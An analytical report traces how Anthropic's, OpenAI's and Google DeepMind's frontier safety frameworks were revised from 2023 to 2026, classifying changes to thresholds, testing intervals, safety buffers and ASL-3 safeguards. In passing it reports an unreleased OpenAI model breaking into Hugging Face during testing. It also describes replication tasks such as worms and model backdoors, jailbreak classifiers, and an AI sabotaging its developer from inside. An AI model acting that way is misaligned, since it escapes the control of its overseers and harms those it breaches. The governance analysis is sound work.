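# What the revision histories of frontier AI safety frameworks show about how far ahead they could see

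## What safety frameworks predict and how their revisions can be read

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer names the dangerous abilities it watches for in its most advanced models, describes the level at which each becomes unacceptable, and states what it will do when a model reaches that level. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

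Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the company will do Y. Anthropic (2026) called these "if-then" commitments when it announced the third version of its policy. In a typical example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it gives meaningful help to novices who want to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it ever plans a release.

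A company carries out such a promise in several steps. It starts with a threat model, a plausible route from the AI system to severe harm, such as someone with one undergraduate biology course following the model's instructions. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that route becomes possible. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do and compare the results with the threshold. If the model has crossed it, or if the company can no longer rule that out, the company adds stronger safeguards. Some prevent misuse of the released model (filters, monitoring, restricted access), and others prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays the release, and under some frameworks it also stops development.

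Not every framework has all of these parts. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting a release in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a stated intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in seven. Every company expected to revise its framework, and all twelve documents include provisions for updates.

### Where the idea came from

METR dates the concept to its own work in 2023, and OpenAI also credits METR with first proposing "Responsible Scaling Policies". The proposal and the first policy, Anthropic's, came out almost together. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and the METR post that OpenAI later linked to is dated 26 September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

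Also in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, agreeing to publish frameworks of this kind. Four more have joined since. Only a few laboratories had frameworks before the summit, and most of the smaller developers' frameworks date from after it.

### Three predictions in one document

A company writing a safety framework has to choose and word its thresholds, and pick responses it can actually carry out, before the relevant models exist. Those choices can turn out well or badly, even though a commitment of the form "if X, then Y" doesn't predict that X will happen. It would therefore be a mistake to mark a framework down because some threshold never came into play. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also explicitly commits the company to forecasting how risks will develop, so that it has lead time to build safety and security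 measures.

The first prediction is which capabilities will matter. In 2023 OpenAI chose four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It added that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a process for finding "unknown unknowns". Across the twelve frameworks that METR compared, the most common categories are biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research, while only some companies track persuasion, self-replication, or models that deceive their developers. Because the lists differ, they can't all be equally good guesses. A list can be wrong because it omits a danger that later appears, or because it includes one that the company later decides it cannot measure or need not track.

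The threshold combines two claims, that serious danger begins at this level of ability and that testers will be able to tell when a model has reached it. OpenAI's early thresholds could be quite specific. A model counted as "Medium" in cybersecurity if it made attackers more productive by some margin on key tasks, with more than a twofold saving of time as the example. OpenAI called its levels "speculative" in the same document. Choosing a baseline also takes some foresight, because if a company measures a model's help against whatever tools people already have, the threshold rises as AI tools become ordinary. Three companies have dealt with this by fixing the baseline: OpenAI at the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind at a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel chemical and biological weapons, at something like the best AI models of 2023.

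The last prediction is about feasibility. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. A company that makes this commitment is predicting either that the measures can exist in time or that it could bear to stop. It is also making a prediction about competitors. OpenAI reserved the right in 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and in 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

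A company can get one of these predictions right and another wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic seems to have chosen a good category to track, but its measurement had begun to fail. It is therefore usually better to judge a framework clause by clause than as a whole.

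### Forecast horizon

In this report, a clause's forecast horizon is how long the company could use the clause, as written, to tell whether a new model made the safeguards due. The horizon ends when the company changes or drops the clause, or when a model overtakes it. A model overtakes a clause when the company can no longer use the clause to make that judgment. For instance, the model may get the highest possible score on the specified test, so that nobody can tell whether it is slightly or far above the threshold.

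How long a clause lasted can be measured in calendar time or in model generations, and the two measures can differ widely. A clause that lasted six months through three large jumps in ability was tested harder than one that lasted a year in which its developer released one modest model. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used both measures. It called for a comprehensive reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months' worth of accumulated improvements made after training.

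The same growth in effective compute can take very different amounts of calendar time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustration in which a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. A fourfold step then takes log 4 / log 9 ≈ 0.63 of a year, or between seven and eight months. If progress doubles in Anthropic's sense (two years' worth in one), effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the same step takes a little under four months. A clause that stays usable for exactly two fourfold steps would therefore have a horizon of about fifteen months in the first case and under eight in the second, though it is no worse a forecast when progress is faster. The growth rates are illustrative, but faster growth shortens the horizon whatever the exact rates.

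Model generations are harder to count than days. Under Google DeepMind's rule, versions count as one model if their base capabilities come from the same foundational training run. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Under Google DeepMind's rule, a series of such improvements might count as a single generation, even if the last model could do things the first could not. Calendar time is unambiguous, which is a reason to report it first and then ask which models were released in the meantime.

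### Clarification, extension, relaxation

A company can change a clause in three directions. A hypothetical rule might read, "We will not release a model that can break into a bank's network unaided until outside testers have failed to misuse it."

- **Clarification** restates the rule: "unaided" becomes "with no human input after the first instruction", which is how the testers had read it all along.
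- **Extension** adds to the rule or tightens it: hospitals join banks.
- **Relaxation** asks for less: the company may release the model while the outside testing is still going on.

A change is a relaxation if it allows conduct that would have broken the old rule, and an extension if it rules out conduct that the old rule allowed. If it does neither, it is only a clarification. A single edit can both relax and extend a framework, for example by dropping a testing deadline while tightening the security standard, and then it needs two entries.

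A company's own label for a revision is some evidence of what kind of change it was, but it isn't conclusive. Anthropic described its revision of April 2026 as "mostly clarificatory", but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to one threshold in the same changelog entry. Revisions that make the wording vaguer are the hardest to classify. When a company replaces a list of required controls with a general standard, the new standard may be as strict as the list, or stricter, but outsiders can no longer check. It seems reasonable to count such a change as relaxing what the company can be held to, while leaving open whether its conduct became laxer.

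### The versions and their dates

The table gives every numbered version from the three companies with the longest records. Anthropic's dates come from the changelog in its policy, OpenAI's from the two documents themselves, and Google DeepMind's from its list of editions.

| Company | Version | Date | Days until the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | 392 |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 167 |
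| Anthropic | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 44 |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 286 |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 37 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 27 |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 |
| Anthropic | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 43 |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | latest (150 days old on 5 December 2026) |
| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 | latest (599 days old) |
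| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | 263 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 230 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 207 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | latest (232 days old) |

None of the three appears to have published a later numbered version by 5 December 2026. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026), and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, uses that version's critical and tracked capability levels.

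The table does not rank the companies by foresight. Half of Anthropic's completed intervals are under 44 days and OpenAI's only one is 484 days, but it would be silly to conclude from this that OpenAI saw about eleven times as far ahead.

Versions vary too much in size for their number to show how much a framework has changed. Anthropic's version 2.2 amended a footnote about which insiders its security had to stop, while its version 3.0 was, in the company's words, a "comprehensive rewrite". Google DeepMind's version 3.1 made six changes, three of which Rijo classes as editorial. A company that publishes each small correction as it comes up will appear to revise its framework more than one that saves them for a big release, even if both change the same number of clauses in a year.

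The count also misses changes made in other documents. Since February 2026 Anthropic has kept many of its concrete plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals can change without a new version of the policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed one goal, on finding ways around its own safeguards, on 6 October and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October, while the policy stayed at version 3.4. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the October Roadmap also includes a plan for a further framework, on the pace of AI development, by 15 January 2027. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices match new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) presented this as a companion document and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation",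 so the new framework does not belong in the table, but readers now need both documents to know what OpenAI has promised.

A long interval between revisions does not necessarily mean that the text aged well. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and, by OpenAI's own account, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The table shows version 2's 599 days as stability, but for the last 109 of them OpenAI had publicly called the framework insufficient.

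### Clauses that no model has tested

A clause can also last a long time because no model comes close to the level it describes. OpenAI's framework has had a Critical level for cybersecurity since its first version in December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the first model that the company placed at that level was Astra, on 1 September 2026, some 32 months later. For most of that time, nobody could have learned from experience whether testers could recognise the level or whether the safeguards it called for were practicable. The clause's survival over that period is therefore very weak evidence that it was any good, and the weeks around Astra's assessment are far more informative.

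The age of a clause still in force is only a lower bound on its horizon, because the clause may last another month or another decade. Statisticians call such observations censored. If no model has come close to triggering the clause, even the lower bound is almost no evidence of foresight, since a badly written clause would have lasted just as long. The useful evidence is how a clause fared once a model was near enough for its wording to matter.

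Companies sometimes change a clause before any model tests it, and those revisions are harder to interpret. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite withdrew a promise to contain risk regardless of what competitors did. The company argued that pausing alone could leave the world less safe if less careful developers carried on. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The old clause had not failed in use, but Anthropic no longer believed that it could, or should, keep the promise. The change is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's expectations in 2026 than of how the 2023 wording would have performed.

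### Stated reasons and other reasons

Companies usually explain their revisions, and the explanations are useful but may be incomplete. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six in October 2024, it said that teams had tested often but less thoroughly under the shorter interval. That is plausible, but Anthropic also disclosed, to its credit, that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the old deadline. The old rule may have been both bad for quality and inconvenient to comply with, and an outsider cannot tell how much each consideration influenced the change.

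OpenAI's announcement of August 2026 came after one of its unreleased models, during testing, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had underscored the urgency. The company's own post that day listed two developments that had added urgency to the work, first the incident and then the evidence about Astra. Constantin wrote that the two events had "pushed it there". These accounts are more or less compatible, but they give different impressions of why the framework was due for a rewrite.

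What a revision can show about foresight depends on the reason for it. If Anthropic weakened a clause because experience showed the threat to be smaller than it had thought, its original prediction was wrong. If it weakened the clause because rivals were not bound by anything similar, its prediction about the danger may have been right, and its mistake was about which commitments one company could keep alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone at Anthropic, notes that the policy always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, favors honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.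 If some of them do, they will presumably also say that they have learned from experience. Readers can check that claim by looking at which model the developer was about to release and what the old clause would have required of it.

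## Anthropic's first policy and its revisions up to May 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, when its leading model was Claude 2. Most of the policy concerned models that nobody had yet built, and Anthropic compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it". It borrowed the structure from the US government's biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Those levels cover pathogens that already exist, but Anthropic had to guess what its future models would be like. In the announcement, it wrote that course corrections would almost certainly be necessary.

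The lowest of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-1, was for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left ASL-4 and above undefined, apart from some guesses that it expected to differ greatly from the final version.

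Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would harden its security until criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights, and even states could do so only at significant expense. It would deploy the model only after world-class experts had spent at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic and failed to get help from it that could lead to a catastrophe. If Anthropic wasn't ready, it would pause training. It expected these constraints to be hard to meet and thought they might start to matter "in the next year or two". The forecast was good, as Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards twenty months later.

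### The tests for self-replication

In 2023 Anthropic had no test to publish for the weapons part of the ASL-3 threshold, because it was still working out the threat models with biosecurity experts. It was much more precise about replication. Testers would give the model tasks that a human expert could finish in roughly two to eight hours. The five examples included writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines, hiding a backdoor in an open-source language model, and adding a feature to a piece of web software. The model would get ten tries at each task, with a budget of about $1,000 per try, and would pass the task if it succeeded once. It would meet the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

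This was a strict test, because a model that succeeded on only one try in fifteen at every task would have had about an even chance of triggering it. A model that succeeds with probability p on each try passes a task at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10, which reaches one half when p is about 6.7%. Anthropic reasoned that if a model could do something one time in ten, someone could probably improve it easily until it did so reliably.

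Anthropic also wanted to account for what a thief could get a stolen model to do. A model counted as ASL-3 if fine-tuning, better tools or other extra work could bring it to the threshold for less than 1% of its total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers would have to allow for up to $1 million of such work. They couldn't treat the model's trained refusals as protection, because an attacker could almost certainly remove them for less than 1% of the training cost.

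### The sixfold buffer

Serious testing is too slow to do continuously, so a model might become dangerous between tests. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the level that worried the company.

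Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests give a warning at 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units, gets no warning, and doesn't test again until 4 × 99 = 396 units. The tests then give a warning, and since 600 / 396 ≈ 1.5, effective compute can still grow by about half before the model is dangerous. Anthropic wanted that margin so that training could safely continue while the testers worked. With a threefold buffer, the tests would give a warning at 200 units, and a model tested at 199 would reach 796, past the danger point, before anyone tested it again.

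To set a warning threshold that leaves a sixfold buffer, testers need to know how much effective compute a dangerous model would have and how a model with a sixth as much would score on their tests. Nobody had a dangerous model to measure. Scores also may not rise smoothly with effective compute, so a model might fail a task completely at 100 units and complete it at 400. Anthropic chose the 50% pass mark on the replication tasks to provide the buffer, but it gave no calculation linking the two.

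Anthropic dropped its figure for the buffer in October 2024. It wrote that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer it needed, though it still aspired to have one. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic also disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

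The 2023 rules also used the number in a condition for resuming training after a pause. If a test triggered before the next safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had triggered too early, with a buffer of more than six, and that the model was not close to the next level, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. Since nobody could measure the buffer, that decision would also have rested on judgement.

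### What changed in October 2024

In 2023 Anthropic expected most updates to its policy to be incremental, such as adding a level or slightly modifying the tests. Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, changed much more than that.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "ASL" | Safeguards, and loosely also models | Safeguards only | Clarification |
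| Self-replication | Triggers ASL-3 | Checkpoint that prompts more testing and preparation | Relaxation |
| Automated AI research | A guess about ASL-4 | A capability threshold | Extension |
| Evidence about a model | Tests named in advance | A written case that the model is well below the threshold | Both extension and relaxation |
| Time between tests | Three months, or 4x effective compute | Six months, or 4x effective compute | Relaxation |
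| Extra work on the model | Up to 1% of training cost | Whatever a realistic attacker could do | Relaxation of what outsiders can check |
| Safety buffer | 6x | Informal forecasts | Relaxation |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Many specific measures | Results to achieve | Relaxation of what outsiders can check |
| Oversight | Board, trust and a responsible officer | The same, plus new reports and outside review | Extension |

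Anthropic redefined ASLs so that it could match safeguards to particular abilities. A model that can speed up AI research, for example, may need better protection against theft without needing stronger filters for questions about weapons.

Anthropic explained in its changelog that it had wanted some threshold for replication in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the level it had originally chosen, did not call for ASL-3. It kept the two-to-eight-hour tasks as a checkpoint. When a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, and would start testing for its new threshold on automated AI research. Anthropic had changed its mind about how dangerous an ability was, but the changelog doesn't include the evidence for this change. All of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2, so the original threshold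 had not yet required it to do anything.

Anthropic replaced the tests named in advance with what it called an affirmative case. To keep a model at ASL-2, the company now had to map the likely routes to harm and argue that it had missed no substantial one. It had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful results from a version without safety training. It also had to make an informal forecast of how much the results would improve before the next round of testing. The Chief Executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would then decide whether the case was good enough. Anthropic said it made the change because fixed tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

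Outsiders could no longer compare a published score with a published pass mark. But the burden of proof had shifted toward caution. In 2023 a model stayed at ASL-2 unless it reached a test's threshold, whereas from October 2024 Anthropic had to show that a model belonged at ASL-2 to keep it there.

The longer testing interval, which Anthropic adopted to allow more thorough tests, is harder to defend on the policy's original terms. In version 2.0, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after training were equivalent to tripling effective compute each year. Over the old three-month interval, that is a factor of 3^(1/4) ≈ 1.32, so a model could have gained at most a factor of about 4 × 1.32 = 5.3 by the time a test came due, which is within the sixfold buffer. Over six months, it is a factor of 3^(1/2) ≈ 1.73, and the maximum gain of about 4 × 1.73 = 6.9 exceeds the buffer. This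 calculation is rough, because testers were already supposed to allow for some later improvement. Anthropic also broke no rule, because it dropped the buffer in the same revision.

The 1% rule increased the allowance for a thief's efforts as the developer's own spending rose, although more expensive training runs don't give thieves more resources. That may be a reason to welcome its removal. Asking what realistic attackers could do addresses the risk more directly, but the answer is harder for anyone outside the company to check. The new ASL-3 safeguards are also harder to check. In 2023 Anthropic promised to keep records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, whereas in 2024 it promised "any necessary retention of logs". It also declined to set a number of hours for expert testing because the right pass mark depended on its other defences. It said that it wanted room to adapt as it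 learned more about the risks and the possible safeguards. It did add one new number, an expectation that ASL-3 security would require roughly 5–10% of its employees.

Anthropic listed three further changes as clarifications, but by the definitions used here at least two were relaxations. It removed an ASL-2 commitment to guard against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) because it judged that ASL-2 models were not yet dangerous enough to need it. It also excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic from the scope of ASL-3 security, whereas the 2023 standard had called for some defence against states. The third change allowed access controls and monitoring to replace intensive expert testing when only staff or sufficiently trusted users had access, which made explicit some of the flexibility already in the first policy.

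Anthropic also added commitments to write a Capability Report on each comprehensively tested model and a Safeguards Report on its protections, to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and to tell the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. It promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

### The shortfalls Anthropic disclosed

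When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first policy. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, though it said the extra time let its teams get more out of the model, which improved the results. It had also replaced the placeholder replication tasks with better ones without updating the policy, although an ambiguous clause could be read as requiring an update.

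Some of Anthropic's tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several answers, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. This matters more than the three-day delay because tests without these techniques can underestimate a model's abilities. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low and said it was now tracking such gaps. The remaining shortfall was the missing sixfold buffer.

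Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its own compliance. It fixed one of them, the missing techniques, by changing only its practice. For the other three, it changed the rule: it lengthened the interval, stopped fixing the tests in advance and dropped the buffer. A year of use may have shown which rules were badly made, and for the buffer that explanation is fairly convincing. Still, where practice and policy disagreed, Anthropic usually changed the policy. Outsiders can debate these changes only because Anthropic published the list.

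### The promise to define the next level first

The 2023 policy did not define ASL-4, but Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 capabilities, and the tests that would warn of them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. The same rule would apply at each later level. This was a sensible way to handle poor foresight, because the company didn't need to predict the distant future as long as it stayed one level ahead.

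Anthropic weakened the promise in two steps. In October 2024 it said that it was still working on the thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards, and promised to assess a model against those "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it at ASL-3. This moved the deadline from before training to before deployment, and Anthropic made no separate promise to publish the tests. Then in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

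Anthropic argued that the old promise added needless complexity because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The argument has some merit, since by then the thresholds for weapons and for AI research required different combinations of safeguards, and no single event corresponded to "reaching ASL-3". But Anthropic could have promised to define the next threshold and its tests separately for weapons and for research. It still promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it, but that gives the company much less lead time than working one full level ahead.

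Version 2.1 supplied part of what Anthropic had promised by adding a weapons threshold above the existing one, for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program. Anthropic's working definition was a model that enables a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected such a model to require ASL-4 safeguards but left their details to a future update.

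Few people seem to have noticed the dropped promise until May, when Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had abandoned one of its earliest promises without flagging the change on its main page of policy updates. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic could not simply change its commitments at any time, because the board must approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body set up to hold the company to account. Anthropic later said that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete added this to the article and noted that a linked document did discuss the change, but answered that the original promise had also covered the warning tests.

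Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had published the thresholds and recorded the deletion in the policy's changelog, so it hadn't hidden anything from a careful reader. But the version 2.1 entry on its updates page mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds and not the one it replaced, and the public definitions did not include the tests.

One reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken its promise, because it had not determined that the new model was at ASL-3. Anthropic had not broken the policy then in force, which no longer contained the promise. Under the 2023 wording, the duty would have begun when a model triggered the ASL-3 warning tests. Anthropic had since stopped using tests fixed in advance, so nobody outside the company can say whether or when that would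 have happened.

### Acting because a threshold could not be ruled out

Anthropic announced the ASL-3 safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had not yet determined whether the model needed the safeguards, and it might remove or adjust them if it later found that the model was below the weapons threshold.

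A model crosses that threshold if it would significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background, such as an undergraduate degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic assumed that these people had funding and up to a year, and compared what they could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Under the rule in force since October 2024, the company had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

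A company can lose the ability to rule out a danger before anyone has shown that the danger exists. If a weak model fails at an essential step of making a weapon, that failure is enough to reassure the testers. Once a stronger model does well on every step they can safely examine, they need to know whether a novice could put all the steps together in a real laboratory, and nobody can responsibly run that full experiment.

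Obsolete reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models in internal tests of advising novices on biological weapons. He said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

Anthropic had foreseen this situation in a footnote to version 2.0. It wrote that there might be a "substantial period" when a model was not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still couldn't rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, and so chose to apply the safeguards. It reached that point seven months later. This forecast about the limits of testing may be the best one in the early versions of the policy.

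An advantage of the rule is that bad tests lead to earlier safeguards instead of later ones. It also leaves the company a lot of discretion, because it sets no numerical limit on how much doubt is acceptable. On the same day, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) doubted that the company could rule out the weapons threshold for that model either. He cited the weakness of the evidence and how well models already did against expert virologists on some of the best proxy tests. If he was right, Anthropic should have applied the rule to Sonnet 4 as well.

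The safeguards were ready on time. Anthropic had expected since its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that it might soon need them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic prepared them because upcoming models were increasingly likely to meet the threshold. The main defence against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get around a model's safeguards and let a user extract long chains of instructions. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

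To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. This limit slows theft because a large model's weights take up so much storage. If they took up one terabyte, say, and an intruder could send out only ten megabytes per second without being noticed, copying them would take about 28 hours.

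Much of this matched Anthropic's non-binding plan from October 2024, which included real-time classifiers, further monitoring, rapid responses to jailbreaks and a requirement that several people approve access to weights. The plan did not include the limit on outgoing data. In July 2026 Anthropic was still committed to protections at least as strong for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, although by then it no longer organised its plans for more capable models around ASLs.

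### The change eight days earlier

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the announcement, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. In a footnote to version 2.0, it had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In the version 2.2 footnote, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state.

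"Sophisticated" here meant any insider who had continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. An employee with no special skill at theft would count if their job gave them that access. Anthropic had planned in October 2024 to abolish continuing high-level access to weights and grant only temporary access. Even if it carried out that plan perfectly, the standard would not cover anyone who worked with the weights.

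Anthropic justified the change by pointing to the threats ASL-3 was meant to address. The weapons threshold was about large numbers of novices getting help from an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and the relatively few employees who might be able to steal a model added little to the total risk. The main concern behind the other threshold that called for ASL-3 security, on automated AI research, was that an AI system would sabotage the company from the inside, which doesn't require theft. On this view, the old rule had required more protection than the threats warranted.

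Greenblatt thought that this underrated the risk of theft. Someone might steal a valuable model for reasons unrelated to weapons, the model could then spread widely, and people might get better at drawing out its abilities. ASL-3 security would also have to suffice for every model up to the next threshold, including ones much more capable than Opus 4. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't withstand its own insiders may not withstand organised crime either. Anthropic still listed organised cybercrime among the attackers it had to stop. He also pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew what share of employees had the relevant access, and the change was large if most of the technical staff had it.

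Greenblatt's more serious charge was about timing. He asked why Anthropic would change the rule at that moment unless the security it had ready met the new standard but not the old one. If so, the company might have been in breach before 14 May, because its duty to apply ASL-3 security began once it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Greenblatt acknowledged innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or a late security assessment might have revealed a gap that the company covered in the meantime. He didn't think the immediate danger was great, and he gave Anthropic credit for keeping a public log of changes when most other companies had worse policies.

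In the changelog, Anthropic answers the objection about threats in outline but doesn't mention timing. It called version 2.2 a "minor revision". In its post on the ASL-3 safeguards, it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, which suggests that it considered the problem real but outside the standard. The change was a relaxation by the definitions used here, because a company could comply with the new footnote without guarding against a kind of theft that the old one covered. The size of the relaxation is unclear, partly because "most insider risk" was never very precise.

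A company may revise a rule late in good faith, because it understands a threat best when it is about to face it and may conclude then that the rule was too strict. But a company under pressure to release a model would act the same way, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. Critics still cited the episode the following year. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi wrote that he would rather a company openly give up a commitment than silently change its policy right before a release. "Silently" is a little unfair, since Anthropic published the change and its reasons. But although Anthropic had committed to publishing revisions before they took effect, it had set no minimum notice, so critics had at most eight days to object before the new rule applied to a released model.

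The old footnote lasted 211 days and ended just before the first release it would have applied to, so the public never learned whether Anthropic could meet its requirements.

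## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite: safeguards it could not promise alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, also explained what the company would do if the ASL-3 safeguards were late. It would first look for a temporary measure that gave the same protection, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If it found none, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to go beyond temporary measures.

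The promise covered safeguards that nobody had designed yet. Anthropic expected that a model able to speed up AI progress dramatically would need security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, and possibly stronger. It left the details for later, but wrote that its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, nine months after publishing that edition.

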